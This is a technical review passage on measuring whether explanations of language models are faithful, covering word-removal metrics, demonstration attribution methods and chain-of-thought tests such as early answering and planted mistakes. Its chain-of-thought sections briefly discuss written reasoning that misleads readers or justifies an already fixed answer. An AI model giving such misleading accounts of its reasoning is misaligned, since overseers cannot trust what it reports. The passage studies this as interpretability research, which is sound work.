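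The technique was tested only on classification, where the editor can always aim for a different label. The editor's target is harder to define when the output is a biography. Even on classification, no attribution method consistently beat a random choice of words when the instruction-tuned model sorted news articles by topic.

### Whole sentences and stored knowledge

Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities. Rezaee and colleagues designed their version of the metrics for this situation, and they remove whole sentences instead of words. The tester chooses a sentence in the model's response, and the explanation names the prompt sentences that led to it. The tester then runs the model on those sentences alone, and again on the rest of the prompt without them. If F measures how far a new response still supports the chosen sentence, from 0 to 1, then

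generative sufficiency = F(response to the named sentences)

generative comprehensiveness = F(response to the rest of the prompt)

A good explanation has a high generative sufficiency score and a low generative comprehensiveness score, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention for both. The faithfulness gap is the difference between the two scores.

In one test, the prompt listed facts about a person and told the model to write a biography from those facts alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, Rezaee and colleagues' attribution method had a sufficiency of 0.620 and a comprehensiveness of 0.512, a gap of 0.108, compared with −0.244 for random selection. The method clearly outperformed random selection, but the model still appeared to reproduce much of the content when the sentences identified as crucial were removed.

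Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to knowledge stored in the model's parameters. If the tester deletes the fact that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the model may well mention Warsaw anyway, because it learned about her in training. That doesn't show that the model ignored the sentence when it was there. This resembles the review that contained both "excellent" and "superb", except that the tester can't delete what the model learned in training. Biographies of invented people would avoid this problem but would make the task more artificial.

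The way they calculate F may also keep comprehensiveness high. Their main version uses a separate model to score whether the new response entails or contradicts the chosen sentence, and discards the neutral option. A biography that omits Curie's birthplace should be neutral, but it still gets a score somewhere between entailment and contradiction.

The choice of F can determine whether an explanation is judged faithful. Rezaee and colleagues prompted Llama to rate which prompt sentences had mattered. The faithfulness gap for its answers was 0.066 when F was based on entailment, −0.099 with similarity of meaning, and −0.147 with the probability of the original sentence. A negative gap means that the sentences Llama left out supported its output better than the ones it selected.

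### Interventions the model was trained to handle

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build the out-of-distribution objection into the definition of faithfulness. They require two things of an explanation:

- **Agreement:** its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the model.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

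Suppose an explanation predicts that masking "excellent" will lower the model's raw score for "positive" by 2.0, and the score actually falls by 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.3, the prediction agrees with the result. But if the model was not trained on text with masked words, the test is invalid and the agreement is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, that satisfies the validity condition for masking. Training hides a random share of the tokens in each text, from none to all of them, and the model learns to restore them. It is therefore trained to handle any combination of missing words. They report that its average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

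Under this definition, deleting or zeroing out words is not a valid test of a model trained in the usual way, however large or consistent the effect, so the model's explanations get no score rather than a low one. A less strict option would be to treat validity as a matter of degree and report a figure like Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's out-of-distribution rate next to every removal result. That would keep what is right about the reply to the objection while showing how far the altered inputs were from the model's training data.

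Even when the interventions are valid, an explanation can be faithful for one family of interventions and unfaithful for another, and the definition of faithfulness requires the tester to specify which. Madsen and colleagues define a word's score as the change in the output when that word alone is masked, so the scores match the effects of masking single words by definition. The test is whether they also predict the effect of masking several words together. In the review with "excellent" and "superb", each word might score close to zero even though masking both could reverse the answer.

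### Which assumptions the repairs remove

Soft-NC and Soft-NS no longer need the output to be one of a few labels, because they use the whole vocabulary, and generative sufficiency doesn't need probabilities at all. Only the editor technique still depends on labels. But the Hellinger distance treats a shift in probability from "big" to "large" like any other shift of the same size, although the meaning hardly changes. It also combines all the alternatives, so it can't separate the reasons for "Nashville" rather than "Memphis" from the reasons for naming a city at all, which Yin and Neubig's contrasts were designed to do.

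The fixes have done less to address the assumptions about inputs. Removing words gives a reliable result only if the model can respond normally to the remaining words. Training with masks ensures this for the few models trained that way, and using an editor comes close for classification. Soft masking has not been shown to ensure it, with or without the correction for average scores.

The metrics also attribute a model's output only to individual words or sentences in the text it reads. They therefore miss knowledge stored in the parameters. They also miss a rule that the model can infer only by comparing several demonstrations, since no single word contains it, though removing a complete demonstration does at least leave a well-formed prompt. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the metrics treat that reasoning as part of the input to the answer. A word in the question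 may then get little credit for an answer it determined, because its influence passed through the reasoning.

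## Which examples in the prompt influenced the answer

Demonstrations are a natural unit for explaining in-context learning because removing a whole demonstration leaves a few-shot prompt well formed. It is less obvious what a demonstration's score should measure, because a demonstration can influence an answer in more than one way.

### Supplying the answer and revealing the task

Suppose a prompt reads a → 6, g → 3, w → 5 and ends with "g →". The model can copy the 3 from "g → 3", so that demonstration supplies the answer. In the letter puzzle from the first section, the answer "iii" appears nowhere in the prompt. The demonstration with "v" matters because it shows that the task is to add two letters rather than double them.

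Word-level scores can represent copying well, since the 3 gets a high score, but they are poorly suited to showing how a model identified its task. In a version of the puzzle with the demonstrations "aa → aaaa" and "k → kkk", the first line fits adding two letters or doubling, the second fits adding two or tripling, and only the pair singles out adding two. No single letter contains that information. An attribution method still has to give every letter a score, and a reader couldn't tell from high scores for "k" that the comparison was what mattered.

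*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) makes a related distinction between task recognition and task learning. A model recognises a task if it can identify it from the kinds of inputs and labels alone, such as film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative". It learns a task if it uses the way inputs and labels are paired to pick up a new mapping.

Models can do well on familiar tasks largely by recognizing them. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones lowered performance only slightly. Models could keep up to 95 percent of the benefit of demonstrations when they saw only the inputs or only the set of labels, provided the format was right. Any of the demonstrations could have conveyed that information, so the question of which one did may have no correct answer.

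When the labels are made up, the pairing of sentences with labels has to matter. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences under labels such as "foo" and "bar". At each label, the model stores the class of the preceding sentence. When the model reaches the new sentence, it finds the labels whose stored class matches and copies them.

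In one set of prompts with six demonstrations, replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class changed the ratio between the two labels' probabilities by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length changed the ratio by only about 8 percent. So the sentence's class mattered far more than its words, which highlighting those words would not show. The lookup also depended on whether any label had appeared twice, which is a property of the whole prompt, not of any single demonstration. The same would be true of a pattern such as the correct option always coming first.

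### One decisive demonstration

A test of demonstration scores needs prompts in which the right answer about influence is known, or at least arguable. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which studies how much of a concept models recover from demonstrations, checks that its demonstrations allow only one concept. Ye and colleagues went further and made a single demonstration decisive. Five of their tasks have two candidate rules each:

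1. Pick the letter at a fixed position, or pick the odd one out.
2. Add a fixed number of letters, or multiply the number of letters.
3. Answer "True" if the verb is "like" rather than "love", or if the object is a city rather than an animal.
4. Answer "True" if the verb ends in "-ing", or if the sentence begins with "The".
5. Answer "True" if the sentence contains an adjective, or if it has title-case capitals.

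All but one of the demonstrations in a prompt fit both rules. The exception, which Ye and colleagues call the aha example, eliminates one rule when compared with any other demonstration. A sixth task is simple recall, like the pairs of letters and numbers above. Each task had 360 questions, the two rules were correct equally often, and the aha example could appear anywhere except first.

The six models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Mistral families and had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned them on each task so that they would reliably use the aha example, and analysed only the correct answers. They compared four attribution methods:

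- **Input erasure** hides a demonstration from the model and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.
- **Gradient norm** measures how sensitive that probability is to tiny changes in a token's vector, and ignores the direction of the effect.
- **Input × gradient** multiplies the sensitivities by the values in the vector itself.
- **Integrated gradients** accumulates sensitivities along a path from a prompt of all-zero vectors to the real one.

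The three gradient-based methods score a demonstration by adding up its tokens' scores. Ye and colleagues also applied Yin and Neubig's contrastive approach to every method except integrated gradients, so those scores are meant to show why the model gave the correct answer instead of the one the rejected rule would produce.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts in which the aha example gets the highest score. Top-2 accuracy is the share in which it gets one of the two highest scores. This is a reasonable target because a solver has to compare the aha example with at least one other demonstration. With ten demonstrations, random scores would give accuracies of 10 and 20 percent.

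Erasure generally did best, but it fell well short of 100 percent. For Gemma 2 2B, its top-1 accuracy was 92.2 percent on the task of adding or multiplying and only 50.0 to 56.0 percent on the other four tasks with competing rules. Gradient norm often beat both methods developed to improve on it, and integrated gradients was consistently the worst of the gradient-based methods. Some methods often failed even at recall.

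Ye and colleagues suggest that the problem with integrated gradients is its path. The path for a single word such as "excellent" may pass through milder words such as "decent" and "good", but a point halfway along the path for a few-shot prompt may no longer represent the same task. The missing contrast may also have disadvantaged the method.

A simple baseline that chose the demonstration spelled most like the question and its answer performed fairly well, though gradient norm often beat it. The baseline has a weakness as an explanation, because *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the presence of similar examples did not affect whether models recognised the task.

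Gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models, while asking the model to name the most helpful demonstration worked better on them. With 50 or 100 demonstrations instead of ten, Gemma 2 2B became worse at naming the right one, but gradient-based accuracy held steady or improved, even though chance top-1 accuracy fell to 1 percent at 100 demonstrations. The prompt that asked for the most helpful demonstration also included the correct answer, so a capable model could identify the aha example by solving the puzzle again, even if this did not reflect how it had reached its own answer.

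The experiment has other limits. Its tasks are synthetic, and the models had special training on them. Ordinary versions of the models showed similar patterns, but with lower scores on three of the tasks. The design also favours erasure, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because hiding the aha example makes a question unsolvable. They separately tested chains of thought, where part of the influence passes through the reasoning.

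### When the model has a default rule

Erasure should find the aha example every time if the question can't be solved without it. To learn why it didn't, Ye and colleagues left the aha example out of the prompt. On the letter-picking task, Gemma 2 2B then answered 98.0 percent of questions correctly when the right rule was to pick the letter in a fixed position, and 0.5 percent when the right rule was to pick the odd one out. When the demonstrations were fully ambiguous, the model nearly always chose by position.

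This default accounts for erasure's result almost exactly. When position is the correct rule, hiding the aha example changes very little, so its rank should be close to random, and erasure should find it about 10 percent of the time. When the odd one out is the correct rule, erasure should nearly always find the aha example. The average of 10 and 100 percent is 55 percent, and the observed figure was 56.0 percent.

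The explanation fits the task about adjectives and capitals less well. Without the aha example, the model was right 68.5 percent of the time under one rule and 31.5 percent under the other. The split was similar for adding and multiplying (34.5 and 65.5 percent), where erasure did very well, but erasure's top-1 accuracy here was only 51.1 percent. Perhaps the model strongly favored one rule on some prompts and the other on the rest. The model's confidence on each prompt would reveal that, but overall accuracy wouldn't.

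It is debatable whether erasure was wrong in these cases. If the model would have chosen by position anyway, the aha example did not change its answer, and a low score for it is correct. Erasure failed to match a reference based on what a solver without preferences would need. Ranking is part of the problem, because some demonstration always comes top, even if every score is close to zero and the right explanation is that the model followed its default. A metric that used the size of the scores as well as their order could count that explanation as correct.

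Facts the model learned in training, like Marie Curie's birthplace in the previous section, cause a similar problem. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), attribution methods can't distinguish a passage that supplies such a fact from an irrelevant passage.

### Demonstrations that duplicate each other

Demonstrations can also be redundant. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 without demonstrations and 0.9 with either or both of two demonstrations. Leave-one-out erases one demonstration at a time from the full prompt and measures the drop in probability. The drop is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 in each case, so neither demonstration gets credit for the 0.4 increase they caused.

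The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with this by averaging over orders of arrival. If A is the first demonstration to enter the prompt, it raises the probability by 0.4 and B then adds nothing. If B enters first, the credits are the other way round. The average is 0.2 each, and the credits add up to the total rise. For n demonstrations, the general formula is

φᵢ = (1 / n!) · Σ [v(demonstrations before i, plus i) − v(demonstrations before i)]

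where v is the probability of the answer and the sum runs over all n! orders.

Shapley values can't distinguish duplicate demonstrations from complementary ones, which work only as a pair, like "aa → aaaa" and "k → kkk".

| | Duplicates | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | 0 | 0.4 |
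| Shapley credit for each | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Someone who plans to delete a demonstration needs to know which column applies, and leave-one-out identifies it correctly in both cases. But leave-one-out is misleading for dividing credit, because its scores total 0 in one column and 0.8 in the other, while the real rise is 0.4. The two scores measure different things, and neither is simply a better version of the other.

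Redundancy is probably common in few-shot prompts. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) models in-context learning as inference about a hidden task, with each demonstration adding evidence. Suppose each of ten demonstrations triples the odds of the right task, starting from even odds. The final odds are 59,049 to 1. Removing one demonstration leaves odds of 19,683 to 1, which lowers the probability by only about 0.00003. Leave-one-out would therefore give each demonstration almost no credit, although together they raised the probability from 0.5 to nearly 1.

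Some of this comes from the scale. Each removal lowers the log-odds by the same 1.1, however many demonstrations there are. But changing the scale doesn't help with exact duplicates, because removing one changes nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem among cooperating AI agents. When every agent had an identical clone, leave-one-out failed because the clone could always do the missing agent's work.

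Computing exact Shapley values takes many tests. Even if order made no difference, 20 demonstrations would give over a million subsets to test. As *TracLLM* (2025) explains for long documents, a tester can instead sample random orders, add the texts one by one and average the change each one causes. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but less accurate for deciding which parts of a context to keep.

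*DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adapted this sampling to demonstrations. It draws several demonstrations from a pool, puts them in a random order and adds them one at a time to a prompt that starts with only the instruction. After each addition, it records how the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions changes. A variant gives more weight to accuracy changes measured when the prompt is short, since a single demonstration usually matters more then.

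The procedure departs from the definition in one detail, updating a demonstration's average only when the change in accuracy exceeds a threshold. It therefore leaves changes of zero out of the average instead of letting them lower it. Followed literally, the procedure would give each duplicate in the example 0.4 rather than 0.2.

Shapley values also depend on the model's answers to prompts the user never wrote, including some with few or no demonstrations. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 2B scored 0 percent on three tasks without demonstrations, apparently because it didn't answer in the required format. Guessing between "True" and "False" would have scored about 50 percent. On such a task, whichever demonstration was added first would get credit for showing the format, and averaging over orders would divide that credit among the demonstrations regardless of what else each one showed.

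### Predicting the effect of removals

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) judge scores by how well they predict what happens when parts of the context are missing. They look for the sources that caused a statement, which may differ from those that support it. For example, if a model misreads a sentence and states something false, that sentence caused the statement without supporting it.

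Their method removes a random selection of sentences, records the probability of the original statement and repeats this, typically 32 times or more. It then fits a linear equation:

log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is absent, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. A penalty pushes most weights to zero. Usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement, so 32 runs were enough in one example with 98 sentences.

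Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two metrics. The first is how much the statement's log-probability falls when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences are removed. For the second, the linear datamodeling score, they remove sentences at random, add up the scores of those that remain as a prediction, and calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. Their method, ContextCite, matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama 3 8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

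The correlation can be high even when the equation is wrong about the prompt the user wrote. Without the penalty, fitting the equation to the four possible prompts in the duplicates example gives each demonstration a weight of about 1.1. The equation then predicts that removing one duplicate from the full prompt will lower the probability from 0.94 to 0.84, but the actual probability stays at 0.9. The equation is linear, so it cannot express that one demonstration makes another unnecessary. The rank correlation over the four prompts is still 0.82.

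The evaluation also used contexts that contain information needed for the answer, rather than demonstrations that reveal a task. ContextCite could treat each demonstration as a source, but its accuracy on articles doesn't show that it would work on Ye and colleagues' puzzles. Removing a random half of the demonstrations would often remove the aha example and leave the model with its default rule.

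In *ContextCite*, leave-one-out is a costly baseline because it needs one run per source. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, developed a way to estimate all the leave-one-out values with far fewer runs when the context is long:

1. Give each piece of context a dial that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), by reducing the attention the model can pay to it.
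2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the output responds to a tiny turn of each dial.
3. Turn all the dials together in random directions and measure how the gradient changes, because the effect of a tiny turn may not predict the effect of complete removal.
4. Average over several random directions to estimate the correction for each piece.

To keep the error at about ε, the method needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, however long the context is. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can reduce this number by more than a constant factor. The guarantee holds if the model is stable, meaning the higher-order corrections shrink quickly.

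Their experiment, which they describe as extremely minimal, used Llama 3.2 1B, one question and 12 short news items. The corrections did shrink over the four orders they measured. They calculated the effect of the item containing the answer exactly and estimated only the rest, so the experiment is a weak test of how well the method estimates large effects. The theory also doesn't address whether leave-one-out is the right target. If two items are duplicates, a perfect estimate would be zero for each, even if the answer depended on the information they share.

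### Finding wrong labels

Another way to judge scores is to corrupt some demonstrations and check whether the scores identify the corrupted ones. *DETAIL* (2024) does this for scores computed with influence functions, a technique from research on training data. An influence function estimates how the error on a test example would change if a training example were given slightly more weight. It does this by estimating how the model's parameters would change, but in-context learning leaves the parameters unchanged.

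*DETAIL* gets around this with a theory that a model learning in context behaves as though it were fitting a small regression internally. The method runs the model once and records an internal vector for each demonstration, taken just before the label. It then fits a regression from these vectors to the labels and calculates influence within that regression:

influence of demonstration i on question q = (∇L_q)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L_i)

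L is the regression's error, and ∇L is the direction in which moving its coefficients increases that error. H is a matrix that accounts for how strongly the data constrain the coefficients. The influence is positive if fitting the demonstration better would also improve the fit to the question. Replacing the question with the demonstration gives self-influence, which is high when the demonstration's label is hard to reconcile with the other labels.

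In the test, 4 of the 20 demonstrations in each prompt had wrong labels. Self-influence found them much faster than chance, whereas leave-one-out was close to random and took about ten times as long to run. Leave-one-out probably failed because one wrong label among 20 hardly changes the answer to a single question.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test with 10 wrong labels among 100 demonstrations. For GPT-J on toxic comments, the 20 demonstrations with the lowest DemoShapley values included 7 of the wrongly labeled ones, compared with 4 for leave-one-out and about 2 expected by chance. When ChatGPT-3.5 predicted income from census data, two simpler methods based on the average accuracy of prompts that include a demonstration did slightly better than DemoShapley, finding 6 wrong labels compared with its 5.

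Finding a wrong label does not explain an answer, because the label may have had no effect on it. A careful reader could find many of the wrong labels without access to the model, and self-influence is calculated without using the question.

The two criteria can rank methods differently. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 38 datasets, using models that learn in context from tables of data rather than text. It measured agreement with exact leave-one-out as a rank correlation, and detection of wrong labels on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one of the two models, the paper's own method agreed with leave-one-out only moderately (0.67) but detected wrong labels better than leave-one-out itself (0.89 against 0.80). Detection therefore does not measure faithfulness to removal effects, because on such a measure no estimate could beat the exact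 values.

DETAIL's agreement with leave-one-out was about zero for both table models (−0.06 and −0.11), and it was no better than chance at finding wrong labels. This is weak evidence about language models, because DETAIL was built for prompts with few demonstrations and these contexts had up to 4,096. Leave-one-out detected wrong labels well in these experiments but poorly in *DETAIL*, so how well a method detects them depends heavily on the setting.

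### Choosing better demonstrations

The most practical test of these scores is whether they help someone write a better prompt. When Llama 3 classified toxic comments, its accuracy was 86.7 percent after adding demonstrations with high DemoShapley values and 21.0 percent after adding those with low values. Leave-one-out scores separated the two groups less well, with accuracies of 80.3 and 40.7 percent. The demonstrations with low DemoShapley values must have had a strong influence, since they pushed accuracy far below chance.

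However, DemoShapley values measure how useful a demonstration is on average rather than what caused a particular answer. A demonstration that corrected ten answers and spoiled ten others would have a value of zero even though it changed twenty. The values also average over different orders of the demonstrations, but a user's prompt has only one order, which can strongly affect the answer.

*DETAIL* reports a similar test in which each method chose 10 of 20 demonstrations to remove. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, accuracy was 74.7 percent when DETAIL made the choice, 65.8 percent with integrated gradients, 66.5 percent with LIME and 65.4 percent with random removal. *DETAIL* attributes the poor results of integrated gradients and LIME to their being designed to score single tokens, since token scores may not add up to a sensible score for a whole demonstration.

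Using scores calculated on Vicuna 7B to choose which demonstrations to remove also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy, by an average of 17.9 percentage points over random removal. This is useful for commercial models that don't expose their internal vectors, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as explanations. Two models can rely on different demonstrations to answer the same question, so a faithful explanation of one needn't fit the other. Scores that transfer this well may mostly reflect which demonstrations are good examples of the task.

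## Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is part of the input it uses to generate its answer, so a tester can change the chain and see whether the answer changes, as with words or demonstrations in the prompt. If the answer changes, it causally depends on the chain. A chain can influence the answer without accurately describing how the model reached it, although many papers treat causal dependence as the chain's faithfulness.

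### Dependence and truthful description

Suppose a user asks a model for 2 + 3, and the model writes "2 + 3 = 5" and answers 5. It would have given the same answer without writing anything, so the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning. The reasoning may still accurately describe the addition the model performed.

An answer can also depend on a chain that misleads the reader. In Agarwal and colleagues' football example, the model's verdict on a throw-in changed with the order of the options. Suppose the model had written its explanation about midfielders before answering, and that deleting this explanation would change the verdict. The verdict would then depend on the chain, but the chain would still be misleading because it leaves out the influence of the option order.

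In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) define post-hoc reasoning as reasoning the model writes after its conclusion is already settled. They accept that such reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful. They still test for post-hoc reasoning because they see no strong reason to trust reasoning that had no effect on the answer. Each test is meant to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, not to prove that the chain is faithful.

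### Four changes to the text

| Test | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain off before the first sentence, then after each sentence in turn, and ask for the answer each time | How often the answer matches the one given after the full chain |
| Adding mistakes | Have another model write a wrong version of one sentence, let the tested model continue the chain from there, and ask for the answer | How often the answer matches the original one |
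| Paraphrasing | Have a model that can't see the question reword the beginning of the chain, let the tested model write the rest, and ask for the answer | Accuracy, compared with the original chain |
| Filler tokens | Replace the chain with a row of "..." tokens of varying length and ask for the answer | Accuracy, compared with no chain |

Early answering and added mistakes test for post-hoc reasoning. Paraphrasing tests whether the choice of words or punctuation carries useful information that a human reader would miss. Filler tokens test whether the extra computing time helps by itself, which Wei and colleagues had tested earlier using a row of dots.

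The chain about the cafeteria's apples has four sentences, so early answering takes five measurements. Suppose the model responds as follows.

| Sentences kept | Last sentence the model reads | Answer | Match with the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 27 | 0 |
| 1 | There were 23 apples at first. | 27 | 0 |
| 2 | Lunch used 20, which left 3. | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | Then 6 more arrived, making 9. | 9 | 1 |
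| 4 | The answer is 9. | 9 | 1 |

The tester plots the matches against the share of the chain that the model has read. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.25 × (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = 0.625, and the area over the curve is 0.375. A model that answered 9 from the start would have an area over the curve of 0. Lanham and colleagues use the area over the curve as their summary score, and higher values mean less post-hoc reasoning. To combine chains of different lengths, they weight each length by how common it is.

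They tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Area over the curve, early answering | Area over the curve, added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
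| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Writing a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time in algebra but less than 10 percent on three sets of science questions. How often chains changed answers was only loosely related to how much they improved accuracy. On logic questions, they often changed the answers but barely improved accuracy, and in text completion they made the answers worse. Paraphrasing the chains left accuracy almost unchanged and filler tokens didn't raise it, so neither information hidden in the wording nor extra computing time seemed to explain why chains helped this model.

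The result for filler tokens may not hold generally. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which additional tokens let models do useful computation, whatever the tokens contained.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also uses the filler test, but for a different purpose. It replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and scores the chain 1 (faithful) if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. This measures whether the answer depends on the chain, much like early answering with every sentence removed. Filler-token results from different papers can therefore measure different things.

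Chains have also become much longer. They averaged four sentences in Lanham and colleagues' work and 144 in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which studied chains from a reasoning model.

### Unneeded chains, silent corrections and odd inputs

The main weakness of early answering is that a low score shows the model didn't need the written reasoning, but not whether that reasoning accurately describes how it got the answer. For the sum 2 + 3, the model answers 5 wherever the reasoning is cut off, so the area over the curve is 0. A made-up justification for a fixed answer would get the same score.

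This affects how to interpret Lanham and colleagues' best-known finding, that larger models produce less faithful reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. But a model that can already do a sum without writing out the steps has less need for a chain. The results show that larger models relied less on their chains for these questions, not whether the chains became less truthful.

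Adding mistakes causes a different problem, because a model that corrects a mistake can get the same score as one that ignores the chain. Suppose the tester changes a sentence in the apple chain to "Lunch used 20, which left 4", and the model continues "Then 6 more arrived, making 9". The answer is still 9, so the test counts this as evidence that the model ignored its chain. But the model may have read the chain, redone the subtraction and followed the rest of the plan. The score would be the same even if the model had written "Wait, that should be 3", which would show a reader that it had noticed the mistake.

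Models can make such repairs because changing the text doesn't change their parameters. Tutek and colleagues argue that a model may reconstruct the missing information from what it learned in training. Similarly, *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate a key idea later in the chain after a tester has deleted it.

A planted mistake can also make a chain look more important than it was. A model that would have answered 5 on its own may answer 6 after reading "2 + 3 = 6" because it follows the text. Tutek and colleagues raise this possibility too. This effect may partly explain why added mistakes gave a larger area over the curve than early answering on all eight of Lanham and colleagues' tasks.

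A truncated chain is also unusual input for a model. If the tester stops the apple chain after "There were 23 apples at first" and asks for an answer, the model may guess when it would normally have kept reasoning. The interruption would then cause part of the change in its answer, as broken sentences do when words are deleted. Lanham and colleagues suggest that unusual input also explains why long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks in their filler test.

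### The importance of a single sentence

Bogdan and colleagues measure the importance of one sentence by letting the model write a different continuation and finish normally, which avoids interrupting it.

1. Keep the chain up to the sentence, and have the model write a new sentence and everything after it, 100 times.
2. Do the same with the original sentence left in place.
3. From the runs without the original sentence, keep only those in which the new sentence has a clearly different meaning.
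4. Compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets.

If p(a) is the share of runs that end in answer a with the original sentence and p′(a) is the share without it, then

importance = Σₐ p′(a) · log( p′(a) / p(a) )

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose 80 percent of the runs are correct with the sentence and 20 percent without it, and all the other runs give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 0.83, using natural logarithms.

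The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect chain. One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning initially pointed to 20. Its thirteenth sentence proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after this sentence does not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model has only made a plan and has not yet done the calculation.

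The same difference appeared across the 20 chains. Sentences containing calculations changed the answers most when answers were forced, while sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step were most important under resampling. The results are compatible because a calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

Resampling gives less reliable importance scores for sentences that the model would almost always write. After "There were 23 apples and lunch used 20", nearly every continuation will subtract 20 from 23, so the score for the subtraction depends on the few unusual continuations that do something else. The method also takes a lot of compute, since 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences comes to 14,400.

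It doesn't solve the problem of repair either. If the model drops the idea of converting to decimal in sentence 13 but returns to it in sentence 20, the final answers will be similar and the original sentence will seem unimportant. *Thought Branches* therefore measures a sentence's resilience, which is how many times a tester must intervene to keep its content from returning. It proposes a second importance score that uses only runs in which the content never appears.

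### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats the chain as a whole, defining it as faithful if everything in the prompt that matters to the answer reaches the answer through the chain. The paper divides this requirement into three properties, which have similar names to the classifier metrics but different meanings.

| Property | What it requires | How to measure it | Closest earlier metric |
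|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The chain alone nearly determines the answer | Uncertainty of a separate model that reads only the chain | Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' test with a second model |
| Completeness | The prompt adds little once the chain is known | Change in the answer's probabilities when the model can't use the prompt | DeYoung and colleagues' sufficiency |
| Necessity | Changing the chain changes the answer | Change in the answer's probabilities when the model can't use the chain | DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness |

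Sufficiency uses entropy as its measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σₐ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

If the separate model gives 9 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each after reading the chain, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives 9 a probability of 1, the entropy is 0, which is the best score. A chain containing only "The answer is 9" would also get the best score, so sufficiency alone is not evidence of good or honest reasoning.

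To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block the model's attention to the prompt or to the chain while it produces the answer, and calculate the KL divergence from the normal probabilities. Blocking attention to the prompt doesn't remove all of its influence. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *CASE*, about a similar technique, that the model forms its internal representation of the chain while it can still see the question, so this representation may retain information from the question. A chain could therefore seem complete because of information that a reader can't find in its text.

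Jia and colleagues also measure completeness and necessity with gradient norms, which Ye and colleagues used to measure sensitivity to demonstrations. If the sensitivities add up to 30 for the prompt, 60 for the chain and 10 for the answer itself, the prompt's share is 0.3 and the chain's share is 0.6. A low share for the prompt indicates completeness, and a high share for the chain indicates necessity. But the shares come from sums over tokens, so a long chain can have a large share even if no part of it matters much.

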